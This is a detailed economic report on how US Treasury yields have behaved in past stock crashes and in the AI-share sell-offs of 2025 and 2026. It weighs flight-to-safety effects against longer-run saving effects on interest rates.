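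The S&P 500 fell by about 20% on October 19, 1987. The next morning the Fed promised to supply cash to the financial system, and it then pushed the overnight rate from over 7.5% to about 7% (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). Within two weeks the 10-year Treasury yield had dropped by about 1.3 percentage points. The Fed's action explains little of that drop. Even if investors had expected the overnight rate to stay a full point lower for three years, the 10-year yield would have fallen by only 0.3 points. Investors must also have expected a recession, or accepted a much lower return in exchange for safety.

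No recession followed the 1987 crash, as Nygaard (2020) points out in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash (U.S. Historical)*. By March 1988 the Fed was tightening again, according to the New York Fed's *Monetary Policy and Open Market Operations during 1988*. The 10-year yield averaged 8.86% in November 1987, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (1987), and 8.96% in the last quarter of 1988, according to FRED. Someone who bought a 10-year note a few weeks after the crash had therefore earned little beyond the interest by late 1988.

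If AI shares crash and Americans keep spending, 1987 is probably the best guide to what yields would do.

### How often investors flee to safety

Six episodes are too few to show how bonds usually behave when shares fall. Baele, Bekaert and colleagues (2019), in *Flights to Safety*, looked at daily returns on shares and 10-year government bonds in 23 countries from 1980 to mid-2015. They looked for days with three features:

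- Shares fall a lot and government bonds gain a lot.
- Shares and bonds have been moving in opposite directions.
- Share prices are unusually volatile.

They built three statistical models that estimate the probability that a given day is a flight to safety. They count a day as one if there is more than a 50% probability that the most elaborate model and at least one of the two simpler models both identify it as a flight to safety.

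In the United States, 2.27% of trading days qualify, or about six a year. On those days shares lose an average of 2.02% and 10-year Treasuries gain 0.54%, so bonds outperform by about 2.6 percentage points. The Treasury gain corresponds to a fall of roughly seven basis points in the 10-year yield. Across the 23 countries, 94% of episodes last three days or less. At seven basis points a day, lowering the yield by one percentage point would take about 14 such days, more than two years' worth, with no reversal in between.

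These averages don't show whether bonds rise when shares fall, because they include only days when bonds rose. Across the 23 countries, only about a quarter of very bad days for the stock market, when shares fell by more than two standard deviations, were also flights to safety. On the other days, government bonds either fell too or didn't rise enough to qualify.

The most elaborate of the three models also estimates bond returns when a flight ends. In it, a flight lasts about 23 trading days on average, much longer than the episodes that meet all the criteria. Bonds gain 0.42% on the first day and around 0.05% on each later day, about 1.5% in total, then lose about 1.4% on the day the flight ends. An investor who already owns Treasuries can sell them at a good price during the panic, but one who buys after it has started will probably lose money if fear is the only thing holding yields down.

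On these days, American investors moved money from stock funds into government bond funds and money market funds. Money market funds hold short-term debt, so flows into them do little to lower the 10-year yield.

Baele and colleagues found very few flights to safety in the US before 1995, apart from October 1987 and a short spell before the 1990 recession. That fits the change in the stock-bond correlation around the turn of the century. Only 21% of the days with a US flight to safety fell in recessions. So most flights to safety are brief, and a long fall in yields usually takes a weak economy and a Fed that is cutting rates.

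### The internet bust of 2000 to 2003

The closest parallel to a collapse in AI shares is the end of the internet boom, which also followed years of heavy investment in a new technology. The Nasdaq peaked on March 10, 2000, and had lost half its value by December, the same fall that Slok describes. The 10-year yield dropped from an average of 6.26% in March to 5.24% in December.

In May 2000, when the Nasdaq was already down by more than a quarter, the Fed raised its policy rate by half a point to 6.5%, and it didn't start cutting until January 3, 2001. Treasury yields had fallen by a full point by then, because investors could see that the economy was slowing.

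The Fed then cut its rate to 1.75% by the end of 2001, but the 10-year yield barely moved. It averaged 5.04% in the first quarter of 2001 and 5.08% in the first quarter of 2002, according to FRED's *Interest Rates and Price Indexes; 10-Year Treasury Yield, Level*. Investors had already expected many of the cuts, and by early 2002 they were expecting a recovery. An investor who waited for the Fed to start cutting before buying 10-year notes would have missed the first fall in yields and waited more than a year for the second.

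The second fall began in mid-2002. WorldCom collapsed after an accounting fraud, the Nasdaq sank to its final low in October, and the United States prepared to invade Iraq. Inflation was also slowing, and Fed officials worried openly about deflation. The 10-year yield fell from 5.11% in the second quarter of 2002 to 3.62% a year later.

The yearly averages show how much less long-term rates fell than the Fed's policy rate. The policy rate comes from the Federal Reserve (2004) and the 10-year yield from FRED. Real yields come from FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, which covers TIPS with more than ten years left to maturity. This report uses that series because the official 10-year TIPS series starts only in 2003.

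| Year | Fed's rate | 10-year yield | Yield on TIPS of over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.24% | 6.03% | 3.96% |
| 2001 | 3.88% | 5.02% | 3.47% |
| 2002 | 1.67% | 4.61% | 3.13% |
| 2003 | 1.1% | 4.01% | 2.54% |

The Fed's rate fell by about five points, the 10-year yield by two and the real yield by 1.4. The lower real yield therefore accounted for about 70% of the fall in the 10-year yield, and lower compensation for inflation accounted for the rest. Part of the fall in TIPS yields came from the bonds becoming easier to trade, so the real share was probably somewhat smaller.

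### Expected Fed cuts or a lower premium?

The 5-year yield gives a rough way to separate expected short rates from the term premium in 2000 to 2003. A 10-year yield is approximately the average of the 5-year yield and the 5y5y forward rate. Between March 2000 and June 2003, the 5-year yield fell from 6.50% to 2.27%, and the implied forward rate fell from about 6.0% to 4.4%:

fall in 10-year yield ≈ ½ × 4.2 + ½ × 1.6 = 2.9 points

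The first five years of the bond's term account for 2.1 points of the 2.9-point drop. Most of that must reflect expected Fed policy, because the Fed's rate was down to about 1% and investors thought it would rise slowly. The other 0.8 points come from years six to ten, when a recession in 2001 should have been long over. Lower premiums probably explain that part, though investors also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts. By this estimate, expected short rates explain about two points of the drop and lower premiums explain most of the rest. The split could easily be off by half a point, because the 5-year yield also contains a premium.

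Some of the decline reversed within two months. The 10-year yield hit a low of 3.13% on June 13, 2003, and was back at 4.49% by the end of July, according to *10Y Treasury Yield in 2003*, a page of market data. The Fed did not raise its rate for another year. Investors had hoped the Fed would buy long-term bonds to prevent deflation, but they gave up that hope during the summer. Owners of mortgage bonds also sold Treasuries to limit their losses, which made the rise in yields steeper.

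Another part of the decline lasted too long for the crash to be the obvious cause. By June 2006 the economy had recovered and the Fed's rate was back at about 5%, but the 10-year yield averaged only 5.11%, compared with 6.26% in March 2000. About 1.8 points of the 2.9-point fall had reversed with the recovery, and 1.1 points remained. The 10-year TIPS yield was also far lower, at 2.53% compared with about 4.3% in early 2000. Foreign governments' purchases of Treasuries and the long decline in r* probably explain much of the part that remained. The crash may also have contributed, because companies that had overinvested in the 1990s kept their spending low for several years.

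The 1.8 points is the better estimate of how much the bust and the slump lowered long-term yields. The 10-year yield happens to fall by the same amount in the first year of the Fed's 2026 stress test, but that decline took more than three years in 2000 to 2003.

### Why real yields didn't fall in 2008

In the financial crisis, ordinary Treasuries protected investors and TIPS did not. Between October 2007 and December 2008, the ordinary 10-year yield fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the TIPS yield only went from 2.20% to 2.17%. Nearly all of the decline in the ordinary yield was in compensation for inflation, which fell to about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

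The TIPS yield fell early in the crisis, to 1.09% in March 2008. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, it rose from an average of 1.85% that month to 2.89% in November. Investors expected very low inflation or even deflation, which made inflation protection less valuable. Many also needed cash and sold whatever they could, but TIPS had few buyers.

Even ordinary Treasuries took a while to rally in 2008. The 10-year yield was 3.65% on September 10, five days before Lehman failed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Yield Curve Rates* (2008). It was above 4% in mid-October, as stocks plunged. It fell to about 2.1% in December, after Ben Bernanke, by then Fed chair, said the Fed could buy long-term Treasuries and after the Fed cut its policy rate to almost zero.

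TIPS yields are a poor test of Slok's argument during a panic because they can rise when investors sell TIPS to raise cash, even while the expected real short rate is falling.

### March 2020: selling Treasuries for cash

The 2020 crash began with a typical flight to safety. As COVID-19 spread, the 10-year Treasury yield fell from 1.56% on February 19 to 1.10% on March 2, 0.74% on March 6 and 0.54% on March 9, according to FRED. It then more than doubled, to 1.18% on March 18, while shares were still falling.

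Annette Vissing-Jorgensen studied this jump and found that mutual funds, foreign governments and hedge funds had sold Treasuries because they needed cash. Savers were pulling money out of bond funds, and foreign governments wanted dollars to support their currencies and economies. On Sunday, March 15, the Fed said it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries. The 10-year yield fell to 0.73% the next day, but then rose by almost half a percentage point in two days. It fell again once the Fed was buying enough to absorb the sales. By the end of the month, the Fed had bought about $1 trillion.

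The 10-year TIPS yield fell well below zero and then jumped above it, but its monthly average barely changed, from −0.11% in February to −0.12% in March.

For a long-term investor, the failure was brief, and the 10-year yield was back down to 0.76% by March 23, the day stocks hit their low. But a pension fund or hedge fund that had to raise cash on March 18 sold its Treasuries for much less than it could have nine days earlier.

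### 2022: inflation hits shares and bonds

Throughout 2022, Treasuries failed to protect investors against falling stocks. Consumer prices had risen by 7% in 2021, and the Fed raised its interest rate from near zero by more than four percentage points by December 2022. The S&P 500 fell by a quarter between January and October, and Treasuries as a whole lost about 12% over the year.

Between December 2021 and October 2022, the ordinary 10-year yield rose by 2.5 percentage points and the TIPS yield by 2.6, so compensation for inflation hardly changed. This suggests that higher expected inflation over the next decade was not the direct cause of the rise in yields. Real yields rose because investors expected the Fed to raise interest rates to bring inflation down. That lowered TIPS prices too, even though inflation was high.

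In 2022, technology shares fell further than the rest of the market, and anyone who had bought Treasuries to offset those losses lost money on both. If the Fed's fight against inflation causes the fall in AI shares, as in one of the IMF's scenarios, 2022 is a better guide than 2000.

Treasury investors in 2022 also earned very little interest to offset their losses. At a yield of 1.5%, a rise of about 0.2 points over a year causes a price loss equal to a year's interest on a 10-year note. At 5%, it takes a rise of about 0.7 points. Buyers in late 2026 therefore have much more protection against rising yields than buyers had at the start of 2022.

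### April 2025: the tariff sell-off

President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all imports on April 2, 2025, and the S&P 500 fell by 12% in four trading days. In the first two of those days, the 10-year Treasury yield dropped from 4.20% to 4.01%, as Slok would expect. It then rose by almost half a percentage point in a week, reaching 4.48% by April 11.

Real yields rose a lot that week while compensation for inflation barely rose, so fear of inflation can't be the main explanation for the rise in Treasury yields. Tariffs do raise import prices, though, which could have made the Fed slower to cut rates. Hedge funds probably made the rise worse by selling bonds they had bought with borrowed money. The dollar also fell, though higher yields usually attract foreign money and strengthen it. That suggests some foreign investors were reducing their holdings of American assets in general, including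 Treasuries.

Yields didn't simply mirror share prices, either. On April 9 Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days and the S&P 500 jumped 9.5%, but the 10-year yield kept rising for two more days. It was back at 4.17% by the end of the month, without the Fed cutting its rate or starting an emergency bond-buying program.

The April 2025 sell-off is weaker evidence against Slok than 2022 because tariffs caused it. Tariffs were an American policy that could raise inflation and that made foreign investors wonder how the government would treat them. Disappointing AI profits would do neither directly. But April 2025 does show that investors' trust in Treasuries depends on what the US government is doing at the time.

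### How late 2026 differs from 2000

The table compares January 2000, two months before the Nasdaq's peak, with the autumn of 2026. The October 2026 yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds are monthly averages from FRED.

| | January 2000 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year yield | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| 10-year TIPS yield | About 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Gap between the two | About 2.4 points | About 2.4 points |
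| Inflation consumers expect over the next year | About 3% | 3.5% |
| Fed's rate | 5.5%, rising | Roughly 4%, rising |
| Federal debt held by investors, share of GDP | About 35% | About 100% |
| Federal budget, share of GDP | Surplus of about 2% | Deficit of about 6% |

Inflation was also a concern in early 2000, so it weakens the parallel less than you might expect. Rising oil prices had pushed the 12-month increase in consumer prices to 3.8%. The Fed's preferred measure was lower, at about 2.3% for the year, according to a 2004 Federal Reserve report. Bond investors were demanding about as much compensation for inflation as they did in October 2026.

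The bigger difference is the Fed's record on inflation. By 2000, inflation had been fairly low for most of a decade, so in 2001 the Fed could cut interest rates by 4.75 percentage points without making investors fear that inflation would surge. Inflation has now been above the Fed's target for more than five years, and the Fed would probably want clearer evidence of a slump before cutting that fast.

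The Fed also has less room to cut. It lowered its rate by 5.5 points after the internet bust, but from about 4% it can cut by only four, and it would cut that far only in a serious slump. If the fall in the 10-year yield shrank in proportion, it would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.8. That would take the yield from its December 4 level of 5.02% to about 3.7%, still below its low for 2026. The Fed could lower the yield further by buying bonds, which it did not do in 2001 to 2003.

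One difference between 2000 and late 2026 supports Slok's argument. By December 2000 the 10-year yield was more than a percentage point below the Fed's rate because investors already expected large cuts. In late 2026 it is about a point above the Fed's rate, and futures prices imply further rate increases. A crash that made investors stop expecting those increases could lower the 10-year yield even before they expected any cuts.

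Public debt weakens the parallel the most, because no one expects a shortage of Treasuries in 2026. In 2000 the government was repaying its debt, and the Treasury bought back $30 billion of old bonds. Some investors worried that Treasuries would eventually run out and paid more for long-term ones, so part of that year's fall in yields came from expected scarcity rather than the fall in the Nasdaq.

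Yields kept falling after the budget surplus disappeared. Between 2000 and 2003, lost tax revenue, tax cuts and higher spending turned a surplus of 2.3% of GDP into a deficit of 3.4%. Slok could cite this as evidence that investors will accept lower yields even as the budget worsens, but the government then owed about a third of GDP. The same deterioration from a deficit of 6% would take it to nearly 12%, a level the United States has exceeded only in the world wars and the pandemic. In each of those cases, the Fed helped keep the government's borrowing costs down.

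## What Treasury yields did in the AI sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

The 10-year Treasury yield fell in most of the AI sell-offs of 2025 and 2026, usually by a tenth or two of a percentage point, and often rose again within weeks. None of these sell-offs caused a recession, so they show whether nervous investors buy Treasuries but not how far yields would fall if the economy shrank.

| Date | What worried investors | Fall in shares | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
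|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | Nvidia 17%; Nasdaq 3.1% | Down about 10 basis points to 4.53% | Down about as much |
| February 2026 | AI replacing software and office workers | Software shares fell most | About 4.3% to 3.96% | About 4.9% to 4.63% |
| Summer 2026 | Chip profits near their peak | Chip shares more than 20% | Rose | Rose |
| October 15, 2026 | Whether data centers will pay | Nasdaq-100 5.5% over the week | Down 9 to 5.10% | Down 10 to 5.43% |
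| October 22, 2026 | AI profits, the Middle East, France | Nasdaq 2.6% | Down 17 to 4.96% | Down 13 to 5.29% |
| November 5, 2026 | Bans on new data centers | Nasdaq 5.5% | Down, to about 4.84% at midday | Down, to about 5.25% at midday |
| November 20, 2026 | Whether AI spending will pay | Shares fell worldwide | Down 12 to 4.92% | 5.30% at the next close |

### From DeepSeek to the summer of 2026

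DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a model close to the best American ones at a much lower cost, so investors doubted that AI companies would need so many chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Because the news was good for AI but bad for AI profits, both of Slok's arguments pointed to lower yields.

Smaller scares in late 2025 had no consistent effect on Treasury yields. The Nasdaq fell a little over 2% on both November 13 and November 20, but the 10-year yield rose about three basis points on the first day and fell about three on the second. On November 13, investors were also losing hope that the Fed would cut rates in December.

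In February 2026, investors feared that AI would be good enough to displace software companies and office workers. Shares in software companies plunged after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. On February 23, IBM's shares lost about 13% after a widely read scenario described mass white-collar layoffs. The 10-year yield dropped from 4.08% to 4.03% that day, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate*, and reached its low for the year four days later. Slower inflation and the threat of war with Iran also pushed yields down that month.

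Workers don't seem to have responded to that scare by saving more, though such a response would have been good evidence for the precautionary argument. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reported in August that Americans' saving rate was close to its historical low. Bond investors may have expected layoffs that households did not, or they may have wanted something safer than software shares.

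Shares and Treasury prices fell together over the summer. By late August, chip shares had lost more than 20% and Treasury yields had surged (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Bank of America found in late October that AI scares had begun to lower yields after raising them for much of the year.

News of inflation or Fed rate increases lowers both share and bond prices, as it did in 2022. News that a technology company plans to borrow more can do the same, because shareholders worry about the return on the money and bond investors have more bonds to absorb. By October, investors were asking whether the AI spending would continue at all, and such doubt raises bond prices.

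### October 2026: doubts about the returns on data centers

On October 15, the 10-year yield fell by nine basis points even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about the AI investment boom. Bonds sold by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research company Gartner had also estimated that data center operators need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but projected that they would take in only $3.6 trillion.

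This is the best small example so far of what Slok describes. Borrowing became more expensive for AI companies and cheaper for the government, as in the Fed's crash scenario. Yardeni attributes the fall in yields more to slower growth than to fear. If lenders charge more, companies build fewer data centers, the economy grows more slowly, and yields fall.

Some of the buying was mechanical, though. Trend-following funds had bet on falling Treasury prices and reduced those bets that week, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). Closing such a bet requires buying Treasuries, which pushes yields down further whatever the fund's managers think of AI.

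A week later, the 10-year yield had its biggest daily move since March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It fell by 19.3 basis points to 4.952%, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). Treasury figures reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Falls Below 5% as Tech Stocks Slide* (2026) show a slightly smaller fall of 17 basis points to 4.96%. Meta's shares were down 6.5% and Nvidia's 3.5% during the day, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

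Oil also rose 4% on October 22 to about $113 a barrel, and new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 194,000, a sign of a strong job market. Both should have raised yields. But AI was only one of several reasons to want safety. Robert Tipp, a bond manager at PGIM, also named fighting in the Middle East and France's worsening problems, and told MarketWatch that investors weren't in "an all-out fear-of-recession type of situation."

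Tipp's comment fits the fall in the 2-year yield, which was almost as large, at 18.8 basis points. Investors had been expecting several more Fed rate increases and began to doubt them. But if they had lowered their forecasts of short-term rates for only the next two years, the 10-year yield would have fallen by less than four basis points. The other 15 must have come from lower expected rates in later years, lower premiums, or investors closing bets against Treasuries.

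In the week of October 15, the 10-year yield fell by about three basis points for each 1% drop in the Nasdaq-100. The ratio was similar in the DeepSeek shock, measured against the broader Nasdaq index, and was about two basis points over the part of the internet bust in which the Nasdaq lost half its value. At three basis points per 1%, a 50% fall in technology shares would lower the 10-year yield by 1.5 percentage points. I would not use that as a forecast, because it leaves out the summer of 2026, when yields rose, and because once investors stop expecting certain Fed rate increases, yields can't fall again for the same reason.

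### November and December 2026: elections, then the Fed

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and two days later the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% and the S&P 500 by 4.4%. Investors feared moratoriums on new data centers, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that voters in ten states had decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and backed restrictions in all but one. American shares lost about $3 trillion, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

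Treasury yields fell during the day as investors moved into bonds, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. A week later, yields were at their highest level of the month. Investors were again worried about Fed rate increases, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

Yields again fell and then rebounded after the next sell-off. Anthropic's public share sale raised a record $81 billion but did not revive investors' appetite for AI shares, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall as Investors Seek Safe-Haven Assets* (2026). The 10-year yield then fell 12 basis points in a day to 4.92% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%*, 2026). By December 3, it was back at 5.06% after a one-day rise of 13 basis points (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026).

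On December 2, AI shares and Treasuries both came under pressure. Congressional testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unsettled investors. Nasdaq-100 futures fell 1% and the 10-year yield reached 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). Two days later, shares fell again on worries about OpenAI's revenue, but this time the yield also fell, by about five basis points.

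### How much has AI raised yields?

If the AI boom has pushed yields up, a bust should bring them down even without panic or a recession. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They estimate that about 70% of AI's effect comes from expectations of faster productivity growth and 25% from borrowing by technology companies.

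ING's starting date isn't clear, but the 10-year yield rose 1.38 percentage points from February's low of 3.96% to the October 1 peak of 5.34%. A fifth of that is 0.28 points, of which growth expectations account for about 0.19 and corporate borrowing for 0.07. A bust could reverse more than this, because companies were already spending heavily on AI in February. But a drop of 0.28 points from the December 4 level would leave the yield at about 4.7%, roughly where it was when Slok made the forecast.

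Borrowing had a small effect despite the large amounts involved. AI-related debt sales passed $220 billion by late August, twice the total for all of 2025, Yasmin reports. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that these sales could equal half of the Treasury's sales of notes and bonds by the end of the year. That estimate looks too high, because even if the Treasury sold only $1 trillion more in notes and bonds than it repaid, AI companies would have to borrow another $280 billion in four months to reach half.

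Laubach's estimate for government debt gives a rough check on ING. It implies that $220 billion of debt, about 0.7% of US GDP, would raise long-term rates by only two or three basis points if corporate bonds had the same effect as Treasuries. The effect would be larger if investors expected several more years of such borrowing.

Companies also pay for data centers out of profits. Horwich reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to almost $1 trillion by 2027, which is nearly a fifth of current private investment. Weak home building has offset much of the increase so far. In a bust, lower rates could lead people to build more homes. That construction would absorb some of the savings that data centers no longer used, so yields would fall by less.

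Shareholders' spending also pushes rates up. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that gains in share prices since ChatGPT's release have raised yearly consumption by 0.5% to 1% of GDP. With the invented slopes used earlier, that raises r* by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points, and a crash that erased the gains would reverse that increase.

Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks the federal deficit is the real cause of high yields. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, divides the country's borrowing from abroad among the groups that save or borrow:

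current account balance = net saving of households + companies + financial firms + government

During the internet boom, nonfinancial companies went from saving more than they invested to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing matched the whole current account deficit. In early 2026, during the current boom, they were still saving more than they invested, while the government was borrowing heavily.

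Brooks is right that AI companies are putting less strain on the supply of savings than internet-era companies did. But companies can raise interest rates without becoming net borrowers. Suppose they save 2% of GDP more than they invest, then use profits to spend an extra 1% of GDP on data centers. They are still net savers, but they lend 1% of GDP less to everyone else, which raises r* by half a point given the earlier slopes.

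The timing is also a problem for Brooks's argument. The data end in the first quarter of 2026, before most of the year's rise in yields, and the deficit was already around 6% of GDP in 2024 and 2025. A deficit that hardly changed can explain why yields are high, but not why they rose by more than a percentage point in seven months, unless investors became more worried about it. Karoui's finding that most of the rise through late May came from higher expected short-term rates suggests that inflation and the Fed mattered more than deficits or AI.

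### Was the November sell-off a natural experiment?

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the November sell-off to test whether deficits explained high long-term yields. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen when investors began to expect fewer data centers. Brooks found "essentially no impact on yields" and concluded that fiscal stress was keeping them high.

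Brooks's own chart shows that the 2-year and 10-year yields fell that week. The 10y10y forward, which covers the ten years that start ten years from now, didn't. That forward is the right rate to look at if AI is supposed to have changed growth for decades, but not if it has caused an investment boom that lasts five years. If such a boom raised short-term rates by one percentage point until 2031, the 10-year yield would rise by half a point and the 10y10y forward wouldn't move.

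Brooks also looked at how bonds reacted to the jobs report on Friday, November 6. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected 70,000, and the 2-year yield rose five basis points. Brooks argues that if investors thought growth depended heavily on AI, the yield should have risen less than it usually does after a surprise of that size, and it didn't. But technology shares partly recovered that day, with the Nasdaq up 1.1%, so the reaction is weak evidence of how yields move when those shares fall. The report also pushed yields up in the same week that the sell-off was pushing them down.

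Even if the crash theory is correct, the sell-off was too small to move yields much. If people cut yearly spending by three cents for each dollar they lose, a $3 trillion loss lowers spending by $90 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. That reduces r* by about 0.14 percentage points. If the effect lasts three years, it lowers the 10-year yield by only four basis points, which is as much as ordinary news moves the yield on many days.

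The cause of the sell-off matters as much as its size. If a state bans new data centers, companies may build them in another state, and a company that can't get a permit in 2027 may still build in 2029. Neither outcome implies that AI is unprofitable. But if disappointing profits caused a collapse, lenders could lose money and workers could lose their jobs, and the Fed would probably cut rates in response. The election could also have changed what investors expected from taxes and government spending, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI on yields from that of fiscal policy.

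October offers a better comparison, because investors then doubted AI's profits. A 30-year yield of around 5% gives roughly equal weight to the 10-year yield and to the forward rate for the 20 years after that, so

change in forward rate ≈ 2 × change in 30-year yield − change in 10-year yield

By this estimate, the distant forward rate fell by about 11 basis points on October 15 and nine on October 22. Brooks's measure covers a shorter period, and two days are too few to settle the argument, especially when funds were closing bets against Treasuries. But they show that very long-term rates can fall in an AI sell-off despite large deficits.

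## When each effect would arrive, and how to tell them apart

A crash in AI shares can lower Treasury yields in an afternoon, but saving changes over years. On October 22, the 10-year yield fell by 19.3 basis points. It has risen or fallen that much in a day only 15 times in the past decade, according to MarketWatch.

Income has been shifting from workers to owners much more slowly. Labor's share of American business output has dropped by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year since 2000. In the earlier example with invented numbers, workers save 5% of their income and owners save 30%. At those rates, the shift lowers r* by about four basis points a year, so it would take five years to match the 10-year yield's fall on October 22. AI might move income to owners several times faster, but the effect would still be slow compared with a sell-off.

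### Two timetables

A flight to safety happens fast partly because some investors follow rules that force them to sell. Nomura, a Japanese bank, estimated in October that if American shares fell another 3%, options dealers and funds with automatic trading rules would have to sell about $134 billion of shares, according to 赵 in *野村：AI增长恐慌取代通胀叙事，美债重获对冲功能*.

Yields can rise again almost as fast. By November 12, the 10-year yield had regained about 15 of the 19 basis points it lost, reaching 5.10%. MarketWatch reported that traders had raised the odds of two Fed rate increases by the end of January from 11% to nearly 70% in a week, after high inflation figures and signs of a stronger job market. Technology shares were falling again that day, but this time Treasury prices fell too.

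A crash keeps yields down for longer only if it weakens the economy. The Fed then cuts its rate over one to three years, and long-term yields stay low until investors expect a recovery. After the internet bust, the 10-year yield took more than three years to reach its low, and well over half of the fall had reversed by 2006.

More has to happen before higher saving can lower rates. Companies have to put AI to use, more income has to go to people who save a lot of it, and data center construction has to slow enough that it no longer absorbs the extra savings. Until then, rates may be higher, as they are during the buildout in Caballero's model. In East Asia, saving rose years after growth sped up.

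Saving out of fear could come much sooner. An accountant who expects to lose a job next year can cancel a holiday this month, before AI has changed anyone's income. The timing of this precautionary saving is therefore closer to that of a crash, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

### Yields can fall before saving rises

These timetables describe when saving and spending change, but bond prices can change earlier. If investors start to expect much higher saving in the 2030s, they will buy long-term bonds now, and forward rates for the 2030s will fall the same day.

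How much a given yield falls depends on how many of its years the change covers. If the term premium stays the same,

change in n-year yield ≈ sum of changes in expected short rates over the next n years ÷ n

Suppose a crash leads investors to expect the Fed's rate to be three percentage points lower for two years. The 10-year yield falls by 300 × 2 ÷ 10 = 60 basis points and the 30-year by 300 × 2 ÷ 30 = 20. Suppose instead that investors expect higher saving to lower short rates by half a percentage point from the sixth year on. The 10-year yield then falls by 50 × 5 ÷ 10 = 25 basis points and the 30-year by 50 × 25 ÷ 30, or about 42.

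| Change in basis points | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | 5y5y forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's rate 3 points lower for two years | −300 | −60 | −20 | 0 |
| Short rates 0.5 points lower from year six on | 0 | −25 | −42 | −50 |

The 5y5y forward rate separates the two cases most clearly. PIMCO uses it as a stand-in for the neutral rate because it covers a period when the effects of the current business cycle should have faded.

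A simple average gives every year equal weight, but the coupons on a bond give more weight to the early years. With a 5% coupon and a starting yield of 5%, the crash lowers the 10-year yield by 73 basis points and the 30-year yield by 36. Higher saving lowers the 10-year yield by 22 basis points and the 30-year yield by 36. The price of the 30-year bond rises by 5.8% in both cases, so it doesn't help identify the cause. The price of the 10-year note rises by 5.8% after the crash but by only 1.7% with higher saving.

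If the extra saving is further away, the 10-year yield may not react at all. A half-point drop in expected short rates from the eleventh year on lowers the 30-year yield by 33 basis points but leaves the 10-year yield unchanged.

A period of high rates before the extra saving arrives can move the 10-year and 30-year yields in opposite directions. If investors expect short rates to be one percentage point higher for five years while companies build data centers, and half a point lower after that, the 10-year yield rises by 25 basis points and the 30-year yield falls by 25. An investor who buys 10-year notes because they expect AI to raise saving and lower rates could therefore lose money even if that eventually happens.

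Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) give little sign that investors expect this path of high rates followed by low ones. If they did, and premiums were the same at every maturity, real yields would be lower on longer bonds. At the close on December 3, TIPS yielded 2.81% for two years, 2.93% for ten and 3.31% for thirty, according to 第一财经. Those figures imply an average real rate of roughly 3.5% for years 11 through 30. Investors could still expect a decline if very long bonds carry a larger premium, but the extra premium would have to be large.

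### What to look for

The table covers the two effects and the disinflation that Warsh expects from AI. A credit spread is the extra yield that a company pays over a Treasury of the same maturity. The slope of the yield curve is the 10-year yield minus the 2-year yield.

| | Higher saving in later years | Flight to safety | Disinflation from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Rise, because owners expect larger profits | Fall | Rise if companies keep part of the gain |
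| TIPS yields | Fall, most at long maturities | Usually fall, but can jump if investors need cash | Little changed, or slightly lower if the Fed cuts early |
| Breakeven inflation | Little changed | Falls | Falls |
| Forward rates for the next two or three years | Unchanged, or higher during the buildout | Fall most | Fall |
| Forward rates beyond five years | Fall | Fall less, and recover later | Little changed if investors trust the 2% target |
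| Slope of the yield curve | Flatter | Steeper once investors expect rate cuts | Slightly steeper |
| Credit spreads | Little changed | Widen | Little changed |

The sell-off of October 22 matches the flight-to-safety column in most rows. Shares fell and the 2-year yield dropped almost as much as the 10-year. Zhao reports that options on one-year and two-year interest rates became much more expensive that day, while the price of options on rates of ten years and longer barely changed. Charlie McElligott, a strategist at Nomura, took this as a sign that investors were rethinking the Fed's next steps. The yearly cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached 1.2% of the amount insured, up from 0.8% in late July.

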